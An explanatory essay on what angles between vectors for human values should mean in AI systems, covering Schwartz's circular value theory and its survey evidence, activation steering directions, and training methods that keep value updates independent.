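# What geometry a learned space of human values should have

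## What it means for values to have a geometry

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or benevolence, that a person treats as a guiding principle across situations. AI researchers often represent values as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Inside a language model (a system that learns to predict text), one vector of several thousand numbers may stand for "more security" and another for "more self-direction", the wish to think and act for oneself. Any two such vectors have an angle between them, whether or not anyone chose it, so designers have to ask what the angle between security and self-direction should be. A small angle represents the two values as similar, a right angle as unrelated, and a wide angle as conflicting.

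The answer matters in practice because developers often adjust models one value at a time. Someone who pushes a model towards security would want to know whether self-direction will drop, and the obvious way to predict this is from the angle between the two values' vectors. How well the angle predicts it depends on what the vectors' numbers represent, which differs greatly between lines of research.

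### From ratings to angles

Suppose four people rate the importance of four values from 1 to 5: benevolence (care for the people close to them), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), power and tradition. Each value then has a vector of four ratings, one per person.

| Value | Ratings by the four people | After subtracting the value's mean (3) | Cosine with benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
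| Benevolence | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1 |
| Universalism | 5, 3, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0.89 |
| Power | 2, 1, 4, 5 | −1, −2, 1, 2 | −0.90 |
| Tradition | 4, 1, 5, 2 | 1, −2, 2, −1 | 0 |

The last column holds the cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (the sum is the dot product) and divide by the two lengths:

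$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

For benevolence and universalism, the products are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The lengths are √10 and √8, so the cosine is 8/√80, about 0.89, and the angle is 27 degrees. The angle between benevolence and power is 154 degrees, and the angle between benevolence and tradition is exactly 90 degrees.

These cosines are also the correlations between the ratings. Pearson's correlation coefficient, the standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is the cosine between two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. Without that subtraction, the cosines are very different. On the raw ratings, benevolence has a cosine of 0.98 with universalism, 0.78 with tradition and 0.59 with power, so power would seem fairly similar to benevolence even though the two values conflict. Because ratings from 1 to 5 are all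 positive, the angle between two vectors of raw ratings is always less than 90 degrees.

Survey researchers often also subtract each person's average across all the values, which changes the angles again. Both subtractions are called centring, so a reported angle means little unless the reader knows which average the researchers subtracted.

### Orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and uncorrelated when their dot product is zero after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. Benevolence and tradition are uncorrelated in the example, yet their raw vectors are only 38 degrees apart. Orthogonal vectors can also be correlated. Suppose four people each pick one of two values, and we write 1 for the value they pick and 0 for the other. If the first two people pick one value and the last two pick the other, the vectors are (1,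 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). These raw vectors are orthogonal even though the values conflict perfectly, with a correlation of −1 once the means are subtracted.

Statistical independence is a stronger condition than either, because it requires that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Suppose the same four people rate hedonism 5, 1, 1 and 5. Its correlation with benevolence is zero, but the two people at the extremes of benevolence gave hedonism a 5 and the two in the middle gave it a 1, so a person's benevolence rating determines their hedonism rating. Independent quantities with finite variance always have zero correlation, but uncorrelated quantities are independent only in special cases, such as when they jointly follow a normal distribution.

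A direction inside a model is a fixed vector, so two directions have a correlation only once someone picks a collection of texts and measures how far each text lies along them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's internal states over those texts, the measurements along directions $u$ and $v$ have covariance $u^\top\Sigma v$. This can be far from zero even when the ordinary inner product $u^\top v$ is exactly zero. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes a remedy called the causal inner product, which amounts to multiplying every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before measuring angles. Concepts that can vary separately should then be roughly orthogonal. The angle between two directions can therefore depend on which inner product is used.

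Nearly right angles are also common by chance in a large space. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this weakened a well-known result. Earlier work had found that separable concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product, and critics then observed that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (Levin, 2026) states that near-orthogonality "establishes representational independence as a default". This is right if it means only that the directions barely overlap. But near-orthogonality does not imply that the quantities they represent are statistically independent in real text, or that a developer can change one without affecting the other.

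### Six places to find the angle

Researchers have given values a geometry in at least six kinds of space.

| Space | What the vector of a value contains | What a right angle means |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings across people | One importance rating per person, minus the value's mean | A person's rating of one value gives no linear clue to their rating of the other |
| Judged similarity of meaning | A position on a map that an algorithm fits to people's similarity judgements | People see the two as middling in similarity, further apart than neighbours and closer than opposites |
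| Text embeddings | The numbers into which a model turns a sentence about the value, minus the average over all the sentences | The two sentences are about as alike as a typical pair in the set |
| Activation directions | The average shift in a model's internal state when a text expresses the value | Moving along one direction leaves the reading on the other unchanged, at that point in the model |
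| Parameter updates | The change in each of the model's weights when training favours the value | A small training step for one value neither helps nor hurts the other |
| Reward scores | One score per response, minus the mean score | Across those responses, a high score on one value gives no linear clue to the score on the other |

Human values already have two distinct spaces, one based on what the values mean to people and the other on how important people rate them. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) studied the first in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*. In the first of their seven studies, 109 psychology students each compared all 120 pairs of 16 values on a slider from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("extremely similar"). The researchers turned the average ratings into a two-dimensional map using multidimensional scaling, which places similar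 things close together. Across all seven studies, with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil, the maps broadly matched those that psychologists draw from importance ratings.

They did not match everywhere. When people sorted values into piles, they mixed the values of openness to change with those of self-enhancement, as if they were separating personal values from social ones. A person can also easily think two values are similar in meaning but care about only one of them. An earlier experiment found a correlation of only −0.26 between how similar people judged two values to be and how far apart they rated them in importance, so either measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

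In *Basic human values*, Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) timed people as they rated values in pairs. People rated the second value faster when it was compatible with or opposed to the first than when the two were unrelated, so opposed values are linked in memory too. A measure that records only how strongly two values are connected would therefore place opposed values as close together as compatible ones. Distinguishing them requires the sign of the cosine.

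*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a questionnaire item can be represented by people's ratings or by numbers from a text-embedding model, and that the same statistics work on both. The paper's questionnaire has 57 items covering 19 values. The raw embeddings had a similar problem to the 1-to-5 ratings. They gave no negative similarities, because all the items share general features of written language. Subtracting the average of the 57 embeddings from each one revealed the negative similarities. The similarities among the 19 values then correlated at 0.74 with those in human data pooled from 49 countries, which is 55% of the variance.

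That agreement has two possible explanations. Text may record how people's priorities are related, or survey answers may follow the wording of the questions, in which case the human correlations were already partly semantic. *semanticfa* (2026) reviews the evidence for the second explanation, including a preregistered test by Hommel and Arslan in which a model trained to predict correlations from wording alone reached r = .59 for single items and r = .84 for whole scales. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and a high correlation between the two spaces cannot distinguish between them.

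Some embedding spaces are even weaker evidence about people, because researchers shaped the angles through training. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) trained a space to place texts close together when they share a value label and a stance, for or against. An angle in that space reflects their labels and training objective as well as anything about values in general.

For parameter updates, the right angle has a precise meaning only for small steps. Let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be the training errors for two values, with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ (the directions in which each error rises fastest). A small step of size $\eta$ that reduces $L_a$ changes the other error like this:

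$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the gradients are orthogonal, the second term vanishes. Over thousands of steps the gradients turn, and the guarantee lapses.

The correlation between reward scores for two values depends on which responses one scores. Safety and helpfulness may be uncorrelated on everyday questions but negatively correlated on dangerous ones. Scores for different values also lack a common unit. Kim and colleagues built a database of such scores, though they use them for evaluation. Language models ranked about 10,000 texts per value, and a statistical model turned the rankings into intensities from −10 to 10, separately for each value. A 6 on security therefore need not represent the same intensity as a 6 on self-direction. One can still correlate the two scores, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but one can't meaningfully add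 them or set an exchange rate between them.

### How researchers extract a value direction and use it

To find a direction for security, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same questions, with one answer in each pair expressing security and the other not. They run both sets through the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, at one layer, or stage of processing. The value direction $v$ is the average for the first set minus the average for the second. To steer the model without retraining it or changing the prompt, they add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while it writes, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 such pairs for each of 20 values, subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each direction, and compared the results by cosine.

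Several choices in this recipe affect the angle. The second answer in each pair is neutral about the value, whereas *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it. For a value such as security, these two contrasts may well give different directions. Centring also affects the angles, because 20 vectors that have lost their common average must add up to zero and so cannot all be orthogonal. If they have equal lengths, their pairwise cosines average −1/19. The extraction method matters too. Abootorabi and colleagues found that some methods gave directions resembling the human pattern and others gave almost no pattern, though both kinds shifted the target value about equally well.

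An average can also hide disagreement among the pairs used to compute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this with the mean cosine between the individual differences and the final vector. If the differences point in many directions, the final vector summarizes them poorly, and the angle between two such vectors tells us little. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Their best example is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes, which look for a direction that separates two cases, distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used the probes to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead.

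The last gap is between a direction and its effect on the model's behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered three models along directions for dozens of behaviours and scored the effect on 67. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions can't represent this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction is steered. The plain cosine between directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of five variants 23%.

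Two behaviours can stay linked even when their directions are exactly orthogonal. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed everything that one behaviour's vector shared with another's, at every layer, and steering with what remained could still bring out the second behaviour. A model's self-reports may also have a different geometry from its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the directions that changed a model's self-reports about risk were geometrically separate from those that changed its choices. A geometry derived from a model's questionnaire answers could therefore be sound and still be little help in predicting how the model acts.

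The design question has three candidate answers. The first is a circle, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that compatible values sit side by side in a ring and conflicting values sit opposite each other. This would put security and self-direction at a wide angle. The second is a set of independent axes, where every pair of values is at a right angle or has statistically independent scores, so that a developer can adjust one value without changing the others. The third is that no single arrangement is correct, because the relations among values vary with the culture and with the framework used to list them.

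## The case for a circle of compatible and opposed values

Before Schwartz, psychologists mostly treated values as a list. The best-known list came from Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, which contained 36 values that he picked to differ as much as possible in meaning and to correlate as little as possible with one another. Later researchers sorted values into broader factors that they treated as independent. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, argued that this did not explain how a person's values fit together. Schwartz's alternative starts from what happens when people act on their values. An action can serve two values at once, or serve one and hinder another.

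The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that Schwartz's theory is now the most commonly used model of values in its field.

### Ten values and their goals

Schwartz defines each value by the goal it expresses, and derives the goals from three problems that every society faces: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating what they do, and keeping their groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from the third problem, because groups need members to restrain impulses that might hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

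| Value | Goal | What it shares with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Desire for pleasant arousal |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Focus on one's own satisfaction |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Social superiority and esteem |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Control of relationships and resources as a defence against uncertainty |
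| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Preserving social arrangements that give certainty |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Putting social expectations before the self |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms | Behaving in ways that protect close relationships |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | Concern for others over selfish interests |
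| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Trust in one's own judgement and comfort with diversity |

The values also form four larger groups, in two opposing pairs. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

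### Why one value helps or hinders another

The argument for these positions is that acting on one value can help or hinder the pursuit of another. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone who seeks personal success is likely to neglect others who need help. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because someone who accepts inherited customs is likely to pass up novelty and excitement. But benevolence and conformity both lead people to act in ways their close group approves of, so one action can often serve both.

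The theory requires only that some values tend to conflict across the many decisions people make, so it allows for exceptions, such as a surgeon who becomes successful by helping patients. If achievement and benevolence usually compete for people's time and attention, then people who give one a high priority should, on average, give the other a lower one. Researchers can therefore test the theory's claim about conflicts between actions by using surveys to measure correlations between priorities.

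The order also depends on whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself, as hedonism does, or for other people or institutions, as tradition does. Schwartz later added another reason for the order. Some values protect people against anxiety and threat, while others express growth and are more likely to motivate people who feel safe. This helps explain why power and security are neighbours, although one sounds aggressive and the other defensive. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) described both main oppositions as universal experiences and added some near-universal conflicts between single values, such as power with universalism and tradition with hedonism.

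### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz always regarded the division into ten values as a matter of convenience. The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel with no natural border between orange and red, and researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19.

"Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values" splits six of the original values. Self-direction becomes freedom of thought and freedom of action, power becomes dominance over people and control of resources, and security becomes personal and societal security. Conformity becomes following rules and avoiding upsetting people, and benevolence becomes caring for one's group and being dependable within it. Universalism becomes concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance. The paper also adds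 two values on the borders between larger groups. Face, which means protecting one's public image, sits between power and security. Humility, which means recognizing one's insignificance, sits between conservation and self-transcendence.

Dividing values more finely can change what researchers find. Psychologists knew that people who value self-direction tend to score high on the personality trait of openness. When Schwartz and colleagues reanalysed older data, only the freedom-of-thought part of self-direction accounted for the link. Similarly, in a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while valuing personal security made no difference. A single "security" direction extracted from a language model may therefore average two values that relate differently to people's other views.

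### How survey answers become a map

The first step is to collect ratings. In the 1994 study, people rated 56 values, such as "social power" and "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating each list of values, people picked their most and least important ones, which anchored their use of the scale. In newer questionnaires, people read one-sentence descriptions of a person, such as someone to whom it is important to be wealthy, rather than rating values directly. They then rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

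The second step is to correlate every value with every other across the respondents, which gives 1,540 correlations for 56 values. The third is to turn the correlations into a map using multidimensional scaling. Schwartz used a version that ignores the exact size of the correlations and keeps only their order, so the higher the correlation between two values, the closer together they should be on the map.

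The four people from the earlier example show how this works. Their ratings give six correlations:

| Pair | Correlation | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Universalism and tradition | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Power and tradition | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Benevolence and tradition | 0 | 6.7 |
| Universalism and power | −0.67 | 8.1 |
| Benevolence and power | −0.90 | 10.0 |

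The distances come from putting benevolence at (0, 0), universalism at (2, 1), tradition at (6, 3) and power at (10, 0). They rise steadily as the correlations fall, so this map is a perfect solution. Many other maps fit equally well, including any rotation or mirror image, so only the relative positions are meaningful.

With dozens of values, no flat map can satisfy every pair. The program starts from some arrangement and keeps moving the points to reduce a measure of error called stress:

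$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between values $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the nearest distance that would respect the order of the correlations. A stress of 0 means the map preserves that order exactly. The main map in the 2012 study had a stress of 0.19 for 48 questionnaire items, so placing them in two dimensions lost some detail.

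The starting arrangement can matter too, since the program may stop at a map that small moves can't improve even though a better one exists. Schwartz and colleagues started from the circle they expected to find, which could have biased the result, but they report very similar results from a neutral start.

In the last step, the researcher uses judgement to find regions that contain the items of one value, and accepts a region if at least 70% of its items could express that value. The theory predicts that the regions will look like slices of a pie, in the order of the circle. The program doesn't force this order on the data, but the researcher drawing the borders knows the theory. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) also cites earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. A more demanding test has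 to use the correlations directly.

### What a circle predicts about correlations

Psychologists call a circular structure of this kind a circumplex. In 1954, the statistician Louis Guttman described the pattern of correlations that identifies one. If the variables are listed in their order around the circle, the correlations in each row of the matrix should fall with each step away from that row's variable, reach their lowest point at the opposite side of the circle, and then rise again on the way back.

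In the strictest version of a circumplex, neighbouring variables are all equally far apart, so the correlation between two variables depends only on the number of steps between them. A quasi-circumplex keeps the order but allows unequal gaps. This version fits Schwartz's theory, which specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them.

In this example there are six imaginary values, A to F, and two values separated by an angle $\theta$ have a correlation of $0.2 + 0.6\cos\theta$. The table compares A's correlations with the other five if the values are independent, if they are spaced 60 degrees apart, and if B to F are 30, 120, 180, 250 and 300 degrees from A.

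| Structure | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circumplex with equal gaps | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Quasi-circumplex | 0.72 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Opposite values need not have a negative correlation. If the correlation between two values separated by an angle $\theta$ were $0.5 + 0.4\cos\theta$, every correlation would be positive, and the values would still form a circle. The circle depends only on how correlations fall and then rise again around it, while their signs also depend on how much all the ratings have in common, which centring changes. "Opposite" on Schwartz's map therefore means "least compatible of all the pairs", a weaker claim than "negatively correlated".

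If values reflected two independent factors, they would cluster along two lines and leave the space between them empty, whereas in a circumplex they also fill that space. In *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, Acton and Revelle (2004) tested ten statistical criteria on simulated data and found four that could tell these two cases apart. Only one could detect whether the axes were equal. It is therefore easier to show that values spread all the way around a circle than that the circle is perfectly regular.

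### The evidence from surveys

The 1994 paper drew on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. Schwartz made a separate map for each sample. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 maps, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. If the four groups were arranged around the circle at random, these pairs would be opposite each other in about a third of the maps, so chance cannot explain the result.

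The ten single values fitted less neatly. Each had its own region in only 29% of samples. In another 39%, eight did and the other two were mixed together. Most of the mixing was between neighbours, as one would expect if values shade into each other. To score the order, Schwartz counted how many swaps of adjacent values it would take to reach the predicted circle. Ten samples matched it exactly, and the median was 1.7 swaps. All but one of the samples were significantly closer to the predicted order than a random arrangement would be. Schwartz concluded that the two oppositions are nearly universal but the exact order of the ten values is not.

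The study's method could also rule out a value. Schwartz had included items for a possible eleventh value, spirituality, but they formed a region in only 42% of samples, even under a relaxed criterion, so he left it out of the theory. In 19 samples, local researchers added values of their own, and nearly all of these fell in the expected regions, such as chastity in tradition.

These results still depended on how people read maps. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, ran what they describe as the first statistical test of the structure. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which items measure which value and how the values should correlate, then measure how far the data depart from this. Schwartz and Boehnke compared several models that constrained the correlations among the values to a circular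 pattern. They used new data from 10,857 people in 27 countries and divided it into two sets of 23 samples, using the second to check the first. In both sets, a modified quasi-circumplex described the data better than a simple circumplex.

As Steinmetz and colleagues point out, the test pooled the correlations from all 46 samples, so it could not show whether the circle held in any one country. Their own meta-analysis sorted 318 correlation matrices into eight clusters, and only three of the clusters fitted the circle well. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007) applied similar methods to a French and a Swiss sample and found little support for the quasi-circumplex. The main problem was that neighbouring values correlated so highly that the analysis could barely distinguish them. This counts against the claim that there are ten separate values in a fixed order,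 but it does not support independent axes either. Independent axes would be at right angles, whereas values this highly correlated point in nearly the same direction.

The 2012 study tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. The first model had a comparative fit index of 0.87, below the minimum of 0.90 that researchers generally want. Schwartz and colleagues then dropped nine of the 57 items and moved one to a different value, which raised the index to 0.92 in the samples using a six-point scale and 0.89 in those using an eleven-point scale. Because they chose these changes by looking at the same data, the improved fit is weaker evidence than it would be in a new sample.

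The theory placed universalism next to self-direction, and benevolence between universalism and the conservation values. In that study's maps, universalism and benevolence swapped places in all 15 samples, although tolerance, one part of universalism, stayed next to self-direction in three of them. The older questionnaire had generally supported the predicted order. Because the reversal was so consistent, the wording of the items is at least a plausible cause. The main opposition remained, with both values still opposite power and achievement.

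Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) ran the largest test of the 19-value version in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They analysed responses from 53,472 people to a revised 57-item questionnaire, given in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020. When they pooled the correlations with equal weight for all 49 groups, the 19 values fell into the predicted order with no reversals. But the predicted order now placed benevolence next to self-direction, as in the 2012 data. The result therefore strongly replicates a revised prediction, but it is weaker evidence on whether the original reasoning could have produced the right order by itself.

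Schwartz and Cieciuch also checked each group separately. They rotated each group's map to line up with the pooled map. For each dimension, they then computed a congruence coefficient, which is the cosine similarity between the two sets of coordinates. A coefficient above 0.90 counted as a match.

| Dimension of the map | Groups that matched | Mean congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal against social focus | 49 of 49 | 0.96 |
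| Growth against self-protection | 40 of 49 | 0.93 |

Three groups (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) fell below 0.85 on the second dimension, which the researchers counted as a clear mismatch. A high coefficient means that a group's map has the same overall shape as the average, but a few neighbouring values can swap places without lowering it much. The "no reversals" result therefore holds for the pooled data but may not hold for each of the 40 groups that matched on both dimensions.

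How closely samples match the overall map seems to depend heavily on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch mention a similar analysis by Ronald Fischer of 53 teacher samples that had answered the older survey. The average congruence with the overall map was only 0.53, compared with 0.95 for the same ten values with the new questionnaire. Part of the early irregularity between samples may therefore have been measurement error.

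The new questionnaire has weak spots of its own. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items for a value consistently, and set the bar at 0.60. Fifteen of the 19 values passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four did worse:

| Value | Groups in which it passed | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 35 of 49 | 0.65 |
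| Achievement | 27 of 49 | 0.60 |
| Personal security | 16 of 49 | 0.58 |
| Humility | 4 of 49 | 0.47 |

Humility was also the least reliable of the 19 values in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, with an alpha of 0.59. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect the idea itself is the problem, because humility can come from concern for others or from submission to social expectations. Its average position on the map matched the theory, but it is hard to trust for any one person. The four larger groups of values were reliable in all 49 cultural groups, with alphas above 0.70.

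Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from the Rokeach values survey, which was not designed to find a circle. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* grouped Rokeach's items into eight of Schwartz's values and mapped them. The map had a congruence of 0.97 with one based on Schwartz's own type of questionnaire. Rokeach had tried to choose values that correlated as little as possible, so Schwartz's choice of items probably doesn't explain the circle.

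### What a model builder can take from the circle

The main lesson for anyone building a value space into an AI system is that the angles between values show how compatible or opposed they are. If ten values were equally spaced around a circle, each would have a cosine of 0.81 with its neighbours, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 with values successively further away, and −1 with its opposite. Making every pair orthogonal replaces all these numbers with 0. The system then treats stimulation as no more opposed to tradition than to self-direction, and it can't use someone's concern for tradition to predict how they feel about novelty.

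Correlations between values are much weaker than this ideal implies. In the 2012 data with the six-point scale, the 171 correlations among the 19 values averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.23, after the analysis allowed for a general tendency to rate everything as important. If they are spread fairly evenly around that average, about two thirds lie between −0.05 and 0.41, which corresponds to angles between 93 and 66 degrees. The average squared correlation is 0.18² + 0.23², or about 0.09, so a typical pair of values shares around 9% of its variance. A right angle is therefore a decent approximation for many individual pairs.

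Treating every pair of values as perpendicular loses information, because the departures from 90 degrees follow a pattern that recurs across dozens of countries. A builder could use the pattern to guess at values for which there is little data, or to check extracted directions. If stimulation came out closer to tradition than to self-direction, the extraction would probably be wrong. Copying the angles from the textbook diagram would be unwise, because the theory fixes only the order of the values, and the gaps in the 2022 map were uneven. The two broad oppositions are the safest part to build on, while the exact position of a value such as humility is too uncertain to justify a hard constraint.

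## The case for independent value axes

Most pairs of Schwartz's values are only weakly correlated, so treating a pair as unrelated is usually a small mistake. The case for independent axes is that accepting this mistake brings practical advantages that a circle lacks.

### What independence would buy

If moving a model along its security axis changed only security, a developer could increase security without retesting the other values. Otherwise, if any of Schwartz's 19 values can affect any other, there are 342 possible side effects to check. Independent axes would also make auditing simpler, because a change in tradition could not cause a drop in the security score.

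Independent axes would also let people combine values they trained separately. One team could train a model to be helpful, another could train the same model to be harmless, and whoever deploys it could add the two changes in any proportion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* for their method, which needs one training run per value. Training a separate model for every mixture would be impractical, since ten values with five possible strengths each give almost ten million mixtures.

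Finally, independent axes don't require anyone to commit to a psychological theory or to an order of values. A built-in order can later turn out to be wrong, as the reversal of benevolence and universalism in Schwartz's own data shows. However, setting every pair of axes at right angles is itself a strong claim about human values.

### Why a large space has room for it

Independence is easy to get in a high-dimensional space, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions stays the same if we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along a coordinate axis. The cosine is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine's mean is 0, also by symmetry, so its standard deviation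 is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Levin works through the case of 768 dimensions, the vector size of a well-known older language model. The cosine between two random directions has a variance of 1/768, so its standard deviation is about 0.036. About 95% of random pairs therefore have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, which puts the angle between them at 86 to 94 degrees. The space has room for 768 perpendicular axes, compared with two on a flat map, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

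This shows only that a model could keep its values apart. The calculation assumes random directions, which training doesn't produce. Levin concludes that directions in such a space are separate by default, so training has to learn the connections between them. If so, a large overlap between two value directions probably reflects something the model has learned, and forcing the angle back to 90 degrees would erase it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports large overlaps, from 0.7 to 0.85, between the directions it uses for steering.

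### Multi-Value Alignment

Xu and colleagues designed Multi-Value Alignment to make the parameter updates for different values independent during training. The method starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The update $\theta_i$ is the change in the weights of the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ after training on data for value $i$.

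Ordinary training on one value can badly damage others. In *VC-Soup*, a later paper from the same group, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on one value at a time and scored its responses with separate reward models. Helpfulness training raised the helpfulness score from −0.27 to 2.37 but lowered harmlessness from −0.52 to −2.56. Harmlessness training raised harmlessness to 1.12 and lowered helpfulness to −1.62.

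Multi-Value Alignment adds a penalty for dependence between updates, which it measures with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Given $m$ paired samples of two quantities, HSIC asks whether samples that are alike on the first quantity also tend to be alike on the second:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The table $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of samples on $X$, and $L$ holds the same for $Y$. The matrix $H$ centres the tables by subtracting averages. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred tables.

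If the similarity of two ratings is their product, HSIC equals the squared covariance. For the four people who rated values earlier, it is 7.1 for benevolence and universalism, 9.0 for benevolence and power, and 0 for benevolence and tradition. Squaring removes the sign, so HSIC can't distinguish compatible values from opposed ones.

Xu and colleagues use a Gaussian similarity instead, which shrinks as two samples move apart. It also detects dependence that correlation misses, such as the U-shaped relation between benevolence and hedonism in the earlier example, but it still has no sign. Since an update is one fixed list of numbers, computing HSIC requires using pieces of it, such as the rows of a weight matrix, as the samples.

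In principle, the method minimizes the DPO losses for all the values plus the HSIC of every pair of updates. To save computation, Xu and colleagues train the values one after another:

$$\theta_i=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_{\text{base}}+\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_i)+\alpha\sum_{j<i}\mathrm{HSIC}(\theta,\theta_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the preference data for value $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on the first value has no penalty, and training on each later value is penalized for dependence on the earlier ones. The final model is $\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_i \omega_i\theta_i$. Earlier merging methods made the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1, but this one lets each weight be anything from 0 to 1, so both updates can apply at full strength. Xu and colleagues call this extrapolation. They then try many sets of weights and keep the models that no other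 model beats on every value.

They tested each part of the method on a dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither penalty nor extrapolation | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| HSIC penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Adding the penalty to extrapolation raised helpfulness from 0.66 to 1.66 and harmlessness from 0.33 to 0.61. The penalty also generally gave better trade-offs than simply requiring the updates to be orthogonal. Each penalized update still worked about as well alone as an ordinary DPO update, so making the updates independent didn't seem to weaken their effect on the target value much.

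The gain of a whole point in helpfulness may not be typical, because it depends on a weak comparison. In the VC-Soup paper, merging ordinary updates without any penalty scored 1.62 on helpfulness, almost as high as the full method here, although it scored only −0.01 on harmlessness. The base model's scores also differ between the two papers, so the test conditions were not identical.

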